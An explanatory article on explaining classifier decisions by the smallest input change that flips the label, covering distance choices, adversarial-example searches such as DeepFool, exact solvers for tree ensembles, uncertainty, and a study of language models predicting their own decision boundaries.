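# The smallest change that flips a classifier's label: its use as an explanation, and why it is not unique where classes overlap

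## What does it mean to explain a decision by the smallest change that reverses it?

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk of a disease. A learning procedure fits the sorting rule to past cases, and the result can contain millions of numbers that no person can read as reasons. One way to explain a single decision without interpreting these numbers is to report the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different label. For example, a refused applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her income had been £15,000 higher.

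### A loan decision with two features

Suppose a bank's classifier uses two features, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. It adds three points for each thousand of income and subtracts four for each thousand of debt, and the bank approves anyone who reaches the threshold of 55 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000 scores 90 − 80 = 10, so the bank refuses her.

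If we plot every possible applicant on a graph, with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the points that score exactly 55 form a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. With more features, the boundary becomes a surface, and a more complicated score can make it very irregular.

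A perturbation is a list of numbers to add to the input, one for each feature. The applicant needs 45 more points, which she could get by earning £15,000 more or by paying off £11,250 of debt. A combination of the two is shorter than either alone if length means straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Raising income by £5,400 and cutting debt by £7,200 yields 16.2 + 28.8 = 45 points, and its length, in thousands of pounds, is √(5.4² + 7.2²) = 9. No shorter perturbation would give her the 45 points, because this one meets the boundary at a right angle.

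In general, for an input x, the minimal perturbation is the p that solves

minimise ‖p‖ subject to label(x + p) ≠ label(x)

where ‖p‖ stands for the length of p. Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, a method that trains a neural network to produce such perturbations, give the version for two labels. Their classifier outputs a probability, the label switches at 0.5, and the length of the smallest p is the shortest distance from x to the decision boundary. With three or more labels, one also has to say whether any other label will do or only a particular one. There is a small technical wrinkle too. The refused applicant can stop exactly on the line, since 55 points count as approval. An approved applicant moving the other way has to go a hair past it, so strictly there is no smallest change for him, only a limit that ever smaller changes approach.

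The choice of distance matters far more. Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the individual changes, so the mixture has a distance of 5.4 + 7.2 = 12.6. Paying off debt alone has a distance of 11.25, which makes it the smallest change. The applicant and the classifier are the same as before, but the smallest change is different, so the term is undefined until a distance is specified.

### Two routes to one formula

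Neural network researchers first used the formula to expose a fault. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation r of least Euclidean length that would make an image classifier f assign a chosen label l to an image x. That is, they sought to minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l. They found perturbations too slight for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples and presented them as blind spots of the networks. The term now covers any input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have been developing competing attacks and defences ever since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with the same weakness in a standard family of image networks.

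*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining a decision to the person who receives it by stating how the input would have had to differ for the decision to be different. This statement, called a counterfactual explanation, is meant to help the person understand why the decision was made, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000.

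The philosophical model is David Lewis's account of "if … had been" sentences, which evaluates them in the closest possible world where the "if" part is true. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reports Lewis's admission that similarity between worlds remained the weak spot of his framework. For a classifier, a distance function d replaces similarity. Wachter and colleagues start from the original input x and search for an input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) small, where y′ is the score the person wants. They increase λ to force the search to reach that score.

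They suggest Manhattan distance as a first choice of d, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Suppose this deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt at the invented bank. Then £15,000 more income is a distance of 1.5 and £11,250 less debt is a distance of 2.25, so the smallest change is now the rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000, a third answer for the same applicant.

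Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity on real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes would bring each student's prediction to the average. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. The weighted Manhattan distance left the grade average at 3.3, raised the exam score to 33.5 and also changed the student's race. The absurd 5.3 arose because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, but Euclidean distance treats a one-point change in either as equal. The change of race, which appeared under both distances, showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

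*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but that organisations should give counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the regulation gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula does not satisfy that right, but the national court could find it enough to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the Court left the finding to the national judges and did not ask for the smallest variation.

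Freiesleben uses two loan examples to show how differently people can use the same formula for finding the smallest change that reverses a decision. In the first, a counterfactual explanation, an applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. In the second, an adversarial example, she gets the loan by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she does, a detail the bank is unlikely to check. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same thing, a view Freiesleben rejects.

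### The rival: a weight for every feature

The main alternative is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a weight for its part in the decision. LIME, a widely used method, creates many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, with copies closer to the input counting more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. SHAP, another common method, divides the classifier's output among the features.

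For the invented bank, an attribution could be the weights 3 and −4. The smallest Euclidean change, (5.4, −7.2), is those weights multiplied by 1.8, so here both explanations involve the same features in the same proportions. This agreement depends on the boundary being straight and on measuring change by Euclidean distance. Under Manhattan distance, the smallest change leaves income unchanged, even though income has a weight of 3 in the score.

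The weights don't show how much the applicant would have to change to reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy score that depends on a single variable. They fit a straight line to the curve around one point and use it to predict where the score would fall to −10. A line fitted very close to the point gives −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. A line fitted over another range gives a value near 0.9, which is a local peak, and the line's slope can even have the opposite sign. The counterfactual is 2.15, where the true score is low enough. They concede that the two kinds of explanation are hard to compare, because a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

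Counterfactuals do not explicitly answer why a decision went as it did, as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers that propose ways of generating them. A counterfactual tells the applicant what would get her the loan. That is a more modest claim than the first of Wachter and colleagues' aims, and it fits the formula better, because the formula contains a distance and a label but no reasons. The formula also does not ensure that she can act on the answer, which might require her to be ten years younger. Recourse, meaning changes a person could actually make to obtain a different decision, therefore needs further conditions.

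### Two kinds of uncertainty

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues claim that their method also implicitly estimates confidence in its explanations. To judge this claim, we need to know what the uncertainty could be about, and it is usually divided into two kinds.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a coin toss, the standard example, as its prototype of aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and a thousand more tosses will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a new coin that you have flipped only a handful of times, so you do not yet know whether it is fair. More flips reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the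 error in the estimated bias after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

The bank faces both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that of every 100 people who earn £30,000 and owe £20,000, 60 repay and 40 do not. The class probability of repayment, the true chance that an applicant with those features repays, is 0.6. This is class overlap: people with identical features end up in different classes. *JUCAL* (2026) lists it under aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that measuring additional features can reduce it, even though more data of the same sort cannot. If the bank has seen only five such applicants, it also has epistemic uncertainty, because it does not know whether this probability is 0.6 or 0.8. The classifier has a sharp boundary in either case, and the smallest change is exactly 9 whether the applicants near the boundary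 are easy to tell apart or thoroughly mixed.

The division is less clean than it looks in the coin example. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses a case like this to show that standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but near zero if it is measured by how many remain.

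*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither simply reducible nor irreducible. In its construction, a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the label but leaves no trace in the ordinary training data. More of those data would not reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation from a different source would remove it. For a loan decision, it is sensible to fix the features first. If the form records only income and debt, any uncertainty that would remain after an unlimited supply of completed forms is aleatoric. Adding a question to the form can change that.

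### Three questions to keep apart

It is easy to check whether a change flips this classifier's label by adding the perturbation to the input and running the classifier again. Verma and colleagues call a counterfactual "valid" if it lands in the desired class. At an income of £35,400 and a debt of £12,800, the applicant scores 106.2 − 51.2 = 55, so her counterfactual is valid. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have worked. Validity doesn't establish this, because a £50,000 rise in income would also be valid. A proposed change can also fail the validity check. EMAP, for example, searches on a surrogate, a differentiable model trained to imitate the classifier, and a change that flips the surrogate's label may not flip the classifier's.

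Szegedy and colleagues noted in passing that their minimiser, the smallest change that flips the label, "might not be unique". If the bank had counted income and debt equally, at three points per thousand each, then under Manhattan distance a rise in income, an equal cut in debt and any mix of the two with the same total would tie for smallest. An explanation that mentioned only debt would be correct, but it would mislead an applicant who could more easily raise their income.

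Another equally good classifier might give a different smallest change. Verma and colleagues note that a counterfactual guarantees the desired outcome only if the classifier has not changed by the time the applicant returns. Szegedy and colleagues had already tested perturbations made for one network on others, and some still caused errors. This gives some hope that explanations carry over, but a change that flips a second network's label need not be the smallest change that does so.

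Suppose the bank has a second classifier, about as accurate on past loans, which gives four points per thousand of income, takes off three per thousand of debt, and approves at 105. The original applicant scores 60 points on it, so she is refused here too, but the smallest Euclidean change that would get her approved is a rise of £7,200 in income and a cut of £5,400 in debt. If she has instead made exactly the change computed from the first classifier, she now scores 55 points on that classifier, which is just enough for approval, but only 103.2 on the second, so a bank using the second would turn her down again. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which models of about equal accuracy give different labels to the same input.

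## How is the smallest change found?

The bank's classifier has a straight boundary, and for any straight boundary a short formula gives the smallest change exactly. Most classifiers in use have curved or jagged boundaries, so a program has to search for the change. Some searches return a change that flips the label but may be larger than necessary, while others prove that the change they return is the smallest.

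### Straight boundaries

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and picks the label by the score's sign. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Adding a perturbation p to x changes the score by w·p. The boundary is where the score is zero, so to reach it p has to satisfy w·p = −f(x).

Many perturbations satisfy this equation. To find the shortest, note that w·p equals the length of w times the length of p times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given length, p therefore moves the score furthest when it points along w, or directly against w if the score has to fall. So we can set p = t·w for some number t. The equation becomes t‖w‖² = −f(x), which gives

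p = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and describes a method for finding small perturbations that mislead image classifiers.

For f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the point (1, 1) has a score of −3. The weights are (3, 4) and ‖w‖² is 25, so p = (3/25) × (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), with a length of 0.6. The new point, (1.36, 1.48), has a score of 4.08 + 5.92 − 10 = 0, so it lies on the boundary.

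Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, gives a different answer. A unit of change counts the same in either feature, but it adds four points in x₂ and only three in x₁. The smallest change is therefore entirely in x₂, and the result is (0, 0.75). A third option is to count only the largest single change. Then x₁ can move as far as x₂ without increasing the distance. Moving both by one unit adds seven points, so the answer is (3/7, 3/7), or about 0.43 each.

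| Change | Euclidean distance | Sum of changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.36, 0.48) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.43, 0.43) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

One decision has three explanations, each provably the smallest under a different distance measure: raising both features but x₂ more, raising x₂ alone, and raising both equally.

With more than two labels, each label has its own score and the classifier picks the label with the highest. The formula then applies to the gap between the current label's score and each other label's score. The smallest change is the one that reaches the nearest boundary, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring label. Suppose one label is 2 points behind and each unit of movement closes the gap by at most 1 point, so its boundary is 2 units away. If another label is 3 points behind but a unit of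 movement can close 5 points, its boundary is only 0.6 units away.

### Curved boundaries

In a neural network, the effect of a small change depends on the input, so no single list of weights works in the formula. DeepFool treats the score as linear for one step at a time. It computes the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how steeply the score rises with each feature at the current point. It then uses the gradient in place of w, takes the step that the formula gives, and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. For two labels, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

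DeepFool can miss the minimum. Suppose the score is f = x₁² + x₂ − 2 and the starting point is (0.5, 0.75), where f = −1. The gradient, (2x₁, 1), is (1, 1) at this point, so the first step is (0.5, 0.5). This leads to (1, 1.25), where f = 0.25. The label has switched, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 0.71, not counting the extra 2%. But the boundary point (1, 1) is only 0.56 from the start. Part of the excess is overshoot, because the score rose faster than the gradient at the start predicted. Trimming the step so that it just reaches the boundary shortens it to 0.59. The rest of the excess comes from the step's direction, which was 45 degrees upward, while the shortest route, (0.5, 0.25), is less steep.

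The gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1), which points the same way as (0.5, 0.25). *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) points out that, under Euclidean distance, the smallest perturbation p always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. If p met the boundary at a slant, we could slide its endpoint a small distance ε along the boundary in some direction v, of length 1, that points partly back towards the start, so that p·v is negative. This would change the squared length from ‖p‖² to about ‖p‖² + 2ε(p·v), with corrections for the curve of the boundary of order ε², which are negligible when ε is small enough. The new perturbation would be shorter and still reach the boundary, so p would not be the smallest. The gradient also meets the boundary at a right angle, because the score is zero everywhere on the boundary, so the gradient and p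 are parallel.

However, a perturbation can meet the boundary at a right angle without being the smallest. In the same example, the perturbation (−1, 1) meets the boundary at a right angle at (−0.5, 1.75), but its length is 1.41, about two and a half times the minimum. The argument also fails at corners, where there is no single perpendicular, and under other distances. For example, the change (0, 0.75) in the linear example meets its boundary at a slant.

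*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses the right angle to correct DeepFool's direction. After DeepFool crosses the boundary, the method computes the gradient at the landing point and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. In the example, the landing point is (1, 1.25), the gradient there is (2, 1), and the perturbation (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.3). The corrected perturbation is 1.2 times as long as the true minimum. Its direction is exactly right, but only because the gradient of this particular score does not depend on x₂. If the corrected perturbation no longer switches the label, the method returns to DeepFool's steps and then corrects again.

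The correction makes a large difference on real networks. For ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient was 0.14 with DeepFool and 0.72 with SuperDeepFool. A true minimum on a smooth boundary would give 1. On a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, SuperDeepFool reduced the median perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09, but needed 37 gradient computations per image instead of 23.

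DeepFool was itself a clear advance in 2015. On one network for handwritten digits, its average perturbation was a fifth as long as that of a popular single-step method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool was greedy and could miss the smallest perturbation, but they believed that it gave good approximations. The ImageNet result shows that its perturbations could be more than three times as long as necessary.

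SuperDeepFool does not always find the smallest change either. On a digit network trained to resist perturbations, a slower method called ALMA found changes with a median length of 1.26, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 5.31 for DeepFool. ALMA needed 1,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool.

Fawzi and colleagues measured how the boundaries of two small image networks curve near 1,000 images. They found the boundaries almost flat in the large majority of directions and strongly curved in only a few. Treating a network as linear is therefore often a decent approximation, but nothing in the approximation shows when a search has run into one of the curved directions.

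### One sum for the label and the distance

DeepFool moves x toward the decision boundary but does not guarantee that the route is short. Wachter and colleagues' search minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where the first term penalises missing the desired score y′ and the second penalises moving far from x. Increasing λ brings the score closer to y′ but allows a longer move.

The linear example can be solved by hand with y′ = 0 and the squared Euclidean distance that Wachter and colleagues used in their first experiment. The best change is the true minimum, (0.36, 0.48), multiplied by 25λ/(1 + 25λ). It covers half the distance to the boundary at λ = 0.04, 96% at λ = 1 and 99.96% at λ = 100. It never reaches the boundary, however large λ becomes, so the search stops raising λ once the score is close enough to y′. If the change is to switch the label, y′ should be slightly past the boundary.

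Starting with a very large λ is simpler, but the distance then hardly counts, and the search tends to settle wherever it first meets the target score. Raising λ gradually makes this less likely, though the search can still end at a local minimum, a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

Suppose a classifier labels blood readings between 2 and 9 as normal, using the score (x − 2)(x − 9), and a patient's reading is 4. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is a fall of 2. But a search that starts at 8 will move up to 9 and report a rise of 5, because it minimizes the squared score, which increases with any small step down from 8. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. This helps, but every run may still miss the smallest change. They also suggest giving people the different local minima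 as a set of alternative explanations.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and reports that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well. These optimisers need gradients, and a decision tree has no useful ones because its output is constant except where it jumps. One remedy is to search on a differentiable surrogate model instead, as EMAP does.

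### Proving that nothing smaller works

The length of any change that flips the label is an upper bound on the length of the smallest such change. To prove that a change is the smallest, we also need a lower bound, a guarantee that every input closer than a certain distance keeps the original label. Testing points one at a time cannot give this guarantee when there are infinitely many points to test.

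Exact solvers avoid this problem by checking whole regions at once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys one approach, which translates the classifier and the distance into logical formulas. A satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula true, then checks whether an input with a different label exists within a given distance. For the linear example under Euclidean distance, the answer is yes at 1, no at 0.5, yes at 0.75 and yes at 0.625. After these four checks, the minimum must lie between 0.5 and 0.625, and each further check halves that range.

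Another approach is mixed-integer programming, which minimises a distance subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It suits networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a variable that is 1 or 0 can record whether the unit is on. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the smallest change is easy to compute. *CONFEX* (2025) uses this approach as a baseline and notes that it is guaranteed to find the smallest valid change if one exists, while gradient searches can fail or return a larger change. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) lists versions for linear models, trees and neural networks.

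The search is difficult because the number of on-off combinations doubles with every unit. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tests its logic-based method on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Those 24 units allow up to 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. A solver can rule out a whole group of combinations at once by proving that none of them contains a shorter change than the best found so far. These networks are still tiny compared with the 50-layer image network on which SuperDeepFool ran. The 2026 paper also limits its comparison with exact closest counterfactuals to tree ensembles, where the search space is finite.

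A tree ensemble combines the votes or scores of many decision trees, each of which applies tests such as "income above £32,000". Only the thresholds matter, so if no tree has one between £32,000 and £35,000, the ensemble treats all incomes in that range the same. The thresholds cut the feature space into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same label. Choosing the box is hard, but the nearest point in a given box is easy to find by moving each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearest edge and leaving the others alone.

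*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares four exact solvers on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. The standard ensemble had 100 trees, each up to five questions deep. When the trees contributed graded scores, the paper's new solver took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per explanation, depending on the dataset, and the leading mixed-integer solver took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Both proved their answers optimal in more than 99% of cases. When each tree cast a single vote, a solver based on satisfiability did best. The largest tests used 500 trees, or 100 trees eight questions deep, with a limit of 15 minutes per search.

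If they run out of time, some of these solvers still report the smallest change found so far and, unlike a gradient search, a lower bound on the length of the smallest possible change. If the change found has a length of 0.65 and the bound is 0.55, that change is at most about 18% longer than the smallest possible one.

*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) tested faster searches that don't prove their answers are the smallest, using five datasets and again 100 trees up to five questions deep. DiCE, a widely used method that samples candidate changes, returned changes that averaged 4.8 times the minimum length in the worst dataset and 1.0 times in the best. It found no valid change for 1% to 17% of inputs. Feature Tweaking, which alters the path through individual trees, failed on 41% to 93%. A loan applicant given a change 4.8 times as long as necessary might give up, even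 though the smallest change could have been realistic.

Their own method does most of its computation in advance. It extracts the ensemble's boxes once and indexes them, so each later query only has to find the nearest suitable box. Queries took from about a millisecond to tens of milliseconds, but on a breast-cancer dataset the preparation took more than nine minutes. At the speeds they report there, the index saves time over the mixed-integer solver only after about 500 queries. On a diabetes dataset, 1,000 exact answers took about eight minutes with the index, including preparation, and almost twelve hours without it. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and extracting them is still the bottleneck for larger models.

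A proof that a change is the smallest applies only to the problem given to the solver, which may leave out a requirement that users care about, such as plausibility. Khouna, Emine and colleagues also checked whether the smallest changes led to plausible inputs, meaning inputs that a separate outlier detector did not flag as unusual. With their new solver, 96% of these inputs were plausible on a census dataset, but only 18% were on a dataset of wheat seeds. Requiring plausibility raised every figure to 100%, but made the search take about two to eleven times as long.

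### Categories and words

So far, every feature has been a number that can change by any amount, but many features, such as occupation and marital status, have no halfway values. A gradient search can easily produce nonsense for them. In the law-school data that Wachter and colleagues used, race was coded as 0 or 1, but their search returned values such as 0.9, −0.3 and −1.0. They fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then kept whichever answer was closer to the original student. This works for a single yes-or-no feature, but ten such features would require 1,024 runs.

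Exact solvers handle categories more naturally. The usual encoding gives each category its own variable, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise, and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. The solver therefore cannot return a fractional value, such as 0.9 for a race. The encoding does make the problem larger, turning the 11 features of the census dataset into 41.

Neither approach determines how far apart two categories are, so neither establishes whether a change of occupation is larger or smaller than a £10,000 rise in income. Wachter and colleagues' weighting does not help, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for any yes-or-no feature on which most people have the same value. Gower's distance, a common compromise, settles the matter only by convention. It divides each numerical change by the full range of that feature, counts any change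 of category as 1, and averages the results over all the features, so a change of occupation is as large as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

The smallest change is even harder to find for text. The usual method swaps important words, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and runs the classifier again after each swap. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels it "adult". Such methods can show that an edit flips the label, but showing that no smaller edit would do so requires ruling out every smaller edit. For a text of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about a million ways to replace one word and about 500 billion ways to replace two.

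### Asking a language model for its own smallest change

Large language models can also act as classifiers, and one possible shortcut is to ask them what would have changed their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. To avoid the problem with text, they built three small tasks in which they could try every possible input. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible inputs. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had 1,600 and 1,936.

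Researchers ran each of seven models on every input, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. They then asked each model to revise each input so that the model's answer would change, and checked the revision by looking up the model's answer to the revised input. They measured distance with Gower's formula, in which a distance of 1 is the whole span of the dataset.

When the models were not told to keep the change small, their revisions nearly always flipped the answer but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 flipped its own answer every time, but on average its revisions went further than necessary by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its revisions were the largest house in the dataset, which has four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Across all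 the models and tasks, only 2.9% of the revisions were the smallest possible.

When asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite error, and most of their revisions were too small to flip the answer. A user who relied on these revisions would wrongly expect the decision to change. On the income task, the average share of revisions that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, it ranged from 10% to 67%, depending on the model. The revisions that did flip the answer were close to the minimum, and o3's exceeded it by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The share of revisions that were exactly the smallest possible rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

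Mayne and colleagues tested whether poor arithmetic or an unstable boundary caused the failures. Poor arithmetic does not explain them, at least for the stronger models, since o3 picked the nearest of four inputs correctly in all 1,000 trials, although Llama 3.3 did so in only 72%. An unstable boundary does not explain them either, since 91% of Llama's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

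A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 written reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote as if some other classifier had made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answer to several candidates raised the share of revisions that worked only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and those that worked overshot by slightly more.

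The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better, but the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. For tasks this small, there is no need to rely on the model's account. Running the model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education finds the smallest change with certainty, and the researchers used this method to mark the models' answers.

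## Does the smallest change show which features mattered?

Suppose a search shows that the refused loan applicant needs £5,400 more income and £7,200 less debt. One might conclude that debt mattered more than income in the refusal. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) make this kind of inference in *FIMAP*, the revised version of EMAP, arguing that features which make up a large part of the smallest perturbation must also "have contributed substantially to the instance's classification". If they are right, one calculation gives both a counterfactual explanation and a feature attribution.

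### A network that produces the change

Most of the searches described so far start over for every input. EMAP and FIMAP share a method that trains a neural network once and then produces a perturbation for any input in a single pass. Training needs only a set of inputs and the classifier's labels for them.

The training program first fits the surrogate, in this case a small neural network, to those labels. It then freezes the surrogate and trains a second network, g, which takes an input x and outputs a perturbation g(x). The program adds the perturbation to x, runs the surrogate on the sum, and compares the result with the opposite of the original label. For a single input, g's training minimises

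−log s(x + g(x)) + λ‖g(x)‖

where s is the probability that the surrogate gives to the other label. The first term is large while the surrogate still favours the old label, and the second penalises length. Freezing matters because training could otherwise reduce the loss by altering the surrogate instead of improving the perturbation.

Minimising this loss pushes the perturbation past the decision boundary. Suppose that moving one unit towards the other label raises the surrogate's log-odds for that label by k, and let s be the probability the surrogate gives it. A further small step then lowers the first term at a rate of k(1 − s) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the perturbation ends where these rates are equal, at s = 1 − λ/k. With k = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is a probability of 90%, past the boundary at 50%. If the boundary is straight, the overshoot makes the perturbation too long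 but leaves its direction correct.

In their 2019 paper, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues report that they first took the direction straight from the surrogate's gradient, but the directions were unstable when they retrained, particularly near the boundary. Adding the second network, g, reduced this instability. Two runs on images of handwritten digits gave perturbations with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9497. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees. That is good repeatability for images with hundreds of pixels, though a heavily penalised network could also repeat the same error.

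Categorical features need different treatment because g cannot add a number to an occupation. For a feature with K categories, g outputs K probabilities, and the program draws a new category from them. The gradient cannot pass through an ordinary random draw, because a slight change in a probability either leaves the drawn category unchanged or switches it completely. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability, divides the results by a number τ called the temperature, and converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

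Suppose g gives "married", "widowed" and "never married" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.1, 2.0 and −0.3. At τ = 1 the shares are 0.33, 0.64 and 0.03. At τ = 0.1 "widowed" has more than 99%, which is almost the same as drawing a single category, but the shares still vary smoothly with the probabilities. Each change of category adds a fixed penalty, η, to the loss.

### Why the result should match LIME

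LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs around the input and reports that model's weights. It draws new samples for each input, so it runs the classifier thousands of times per explanation and is slow on large datasets.

If the boundary is straight near the input, LIME and the smallest perturbation should agree up to a sign. Let the linear model's score be f(x) = w·x + b, with label 1 for positive scores and label 0 for negative ones. The smallest Euclidean perturbation, derived in the previous section, is p = −f(x)w/‖w‖². For an input with label 1, f(x) is positive, so −p points along w. For an input with label 0, f(x) is negative, so −p points along −w. The weights in favour of label 0 are also −w, because a feature that raises the score counts against that label. In both cases, −p is a positive multiple of the weights that support the current label.

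LIME's weights and the smallest perturbation can differ when the boundary is curved, because LIME describes the classifier around the input while the perturbation depends on the nearest point of the boundary. In the earlier example with f = x₁² + x₂ − 2 and the starting point (0.5, 0.75), a linear fit very close to the start gives both features the same weight, but the smallest perturbation, (0.5, 0.25), changes x₁ twice as much as x₂. The cosine similarity between the weights and the perturbation is still 0.95, so the average similarity can be high even when the two methods differ on which feature matters most.

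### The half-moons test

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared the methods on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with some noise. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on 8,000 points and kept 2,000 for testing. The surrogate agreed with the forest on 98.1% of the test points, and g flipped the label of 97.7%. The training procedure scores perturbed inputs with the surrogate, so the 97.7% is probably the rate for the surrogate's labels, not the forest's. The forest's rate could differ, because small perturbations end near the boundary, where the two models are most likely to disagree.

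Over 2,000 points, the mean cosine similarity between LIME's weights and the negated perturbations was 0.936. It rose to 0.964 when Chapman-Rounds and colleagues left out the shortest 10% of perturbations, which implies that the omitted tenth averaged only about 0.68. The methods therefore agreed well except close to the boundary. On a second artificial dataset, which included a region where the classes were mixed, the mean over all points was 0.688.

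This is decent support for the geometry, but half-moons is an easy case, with two features and a mostly smooth boundary. The paper also calls its results comparable to SHAP's, although its reported experiments compare them only with LIME's.

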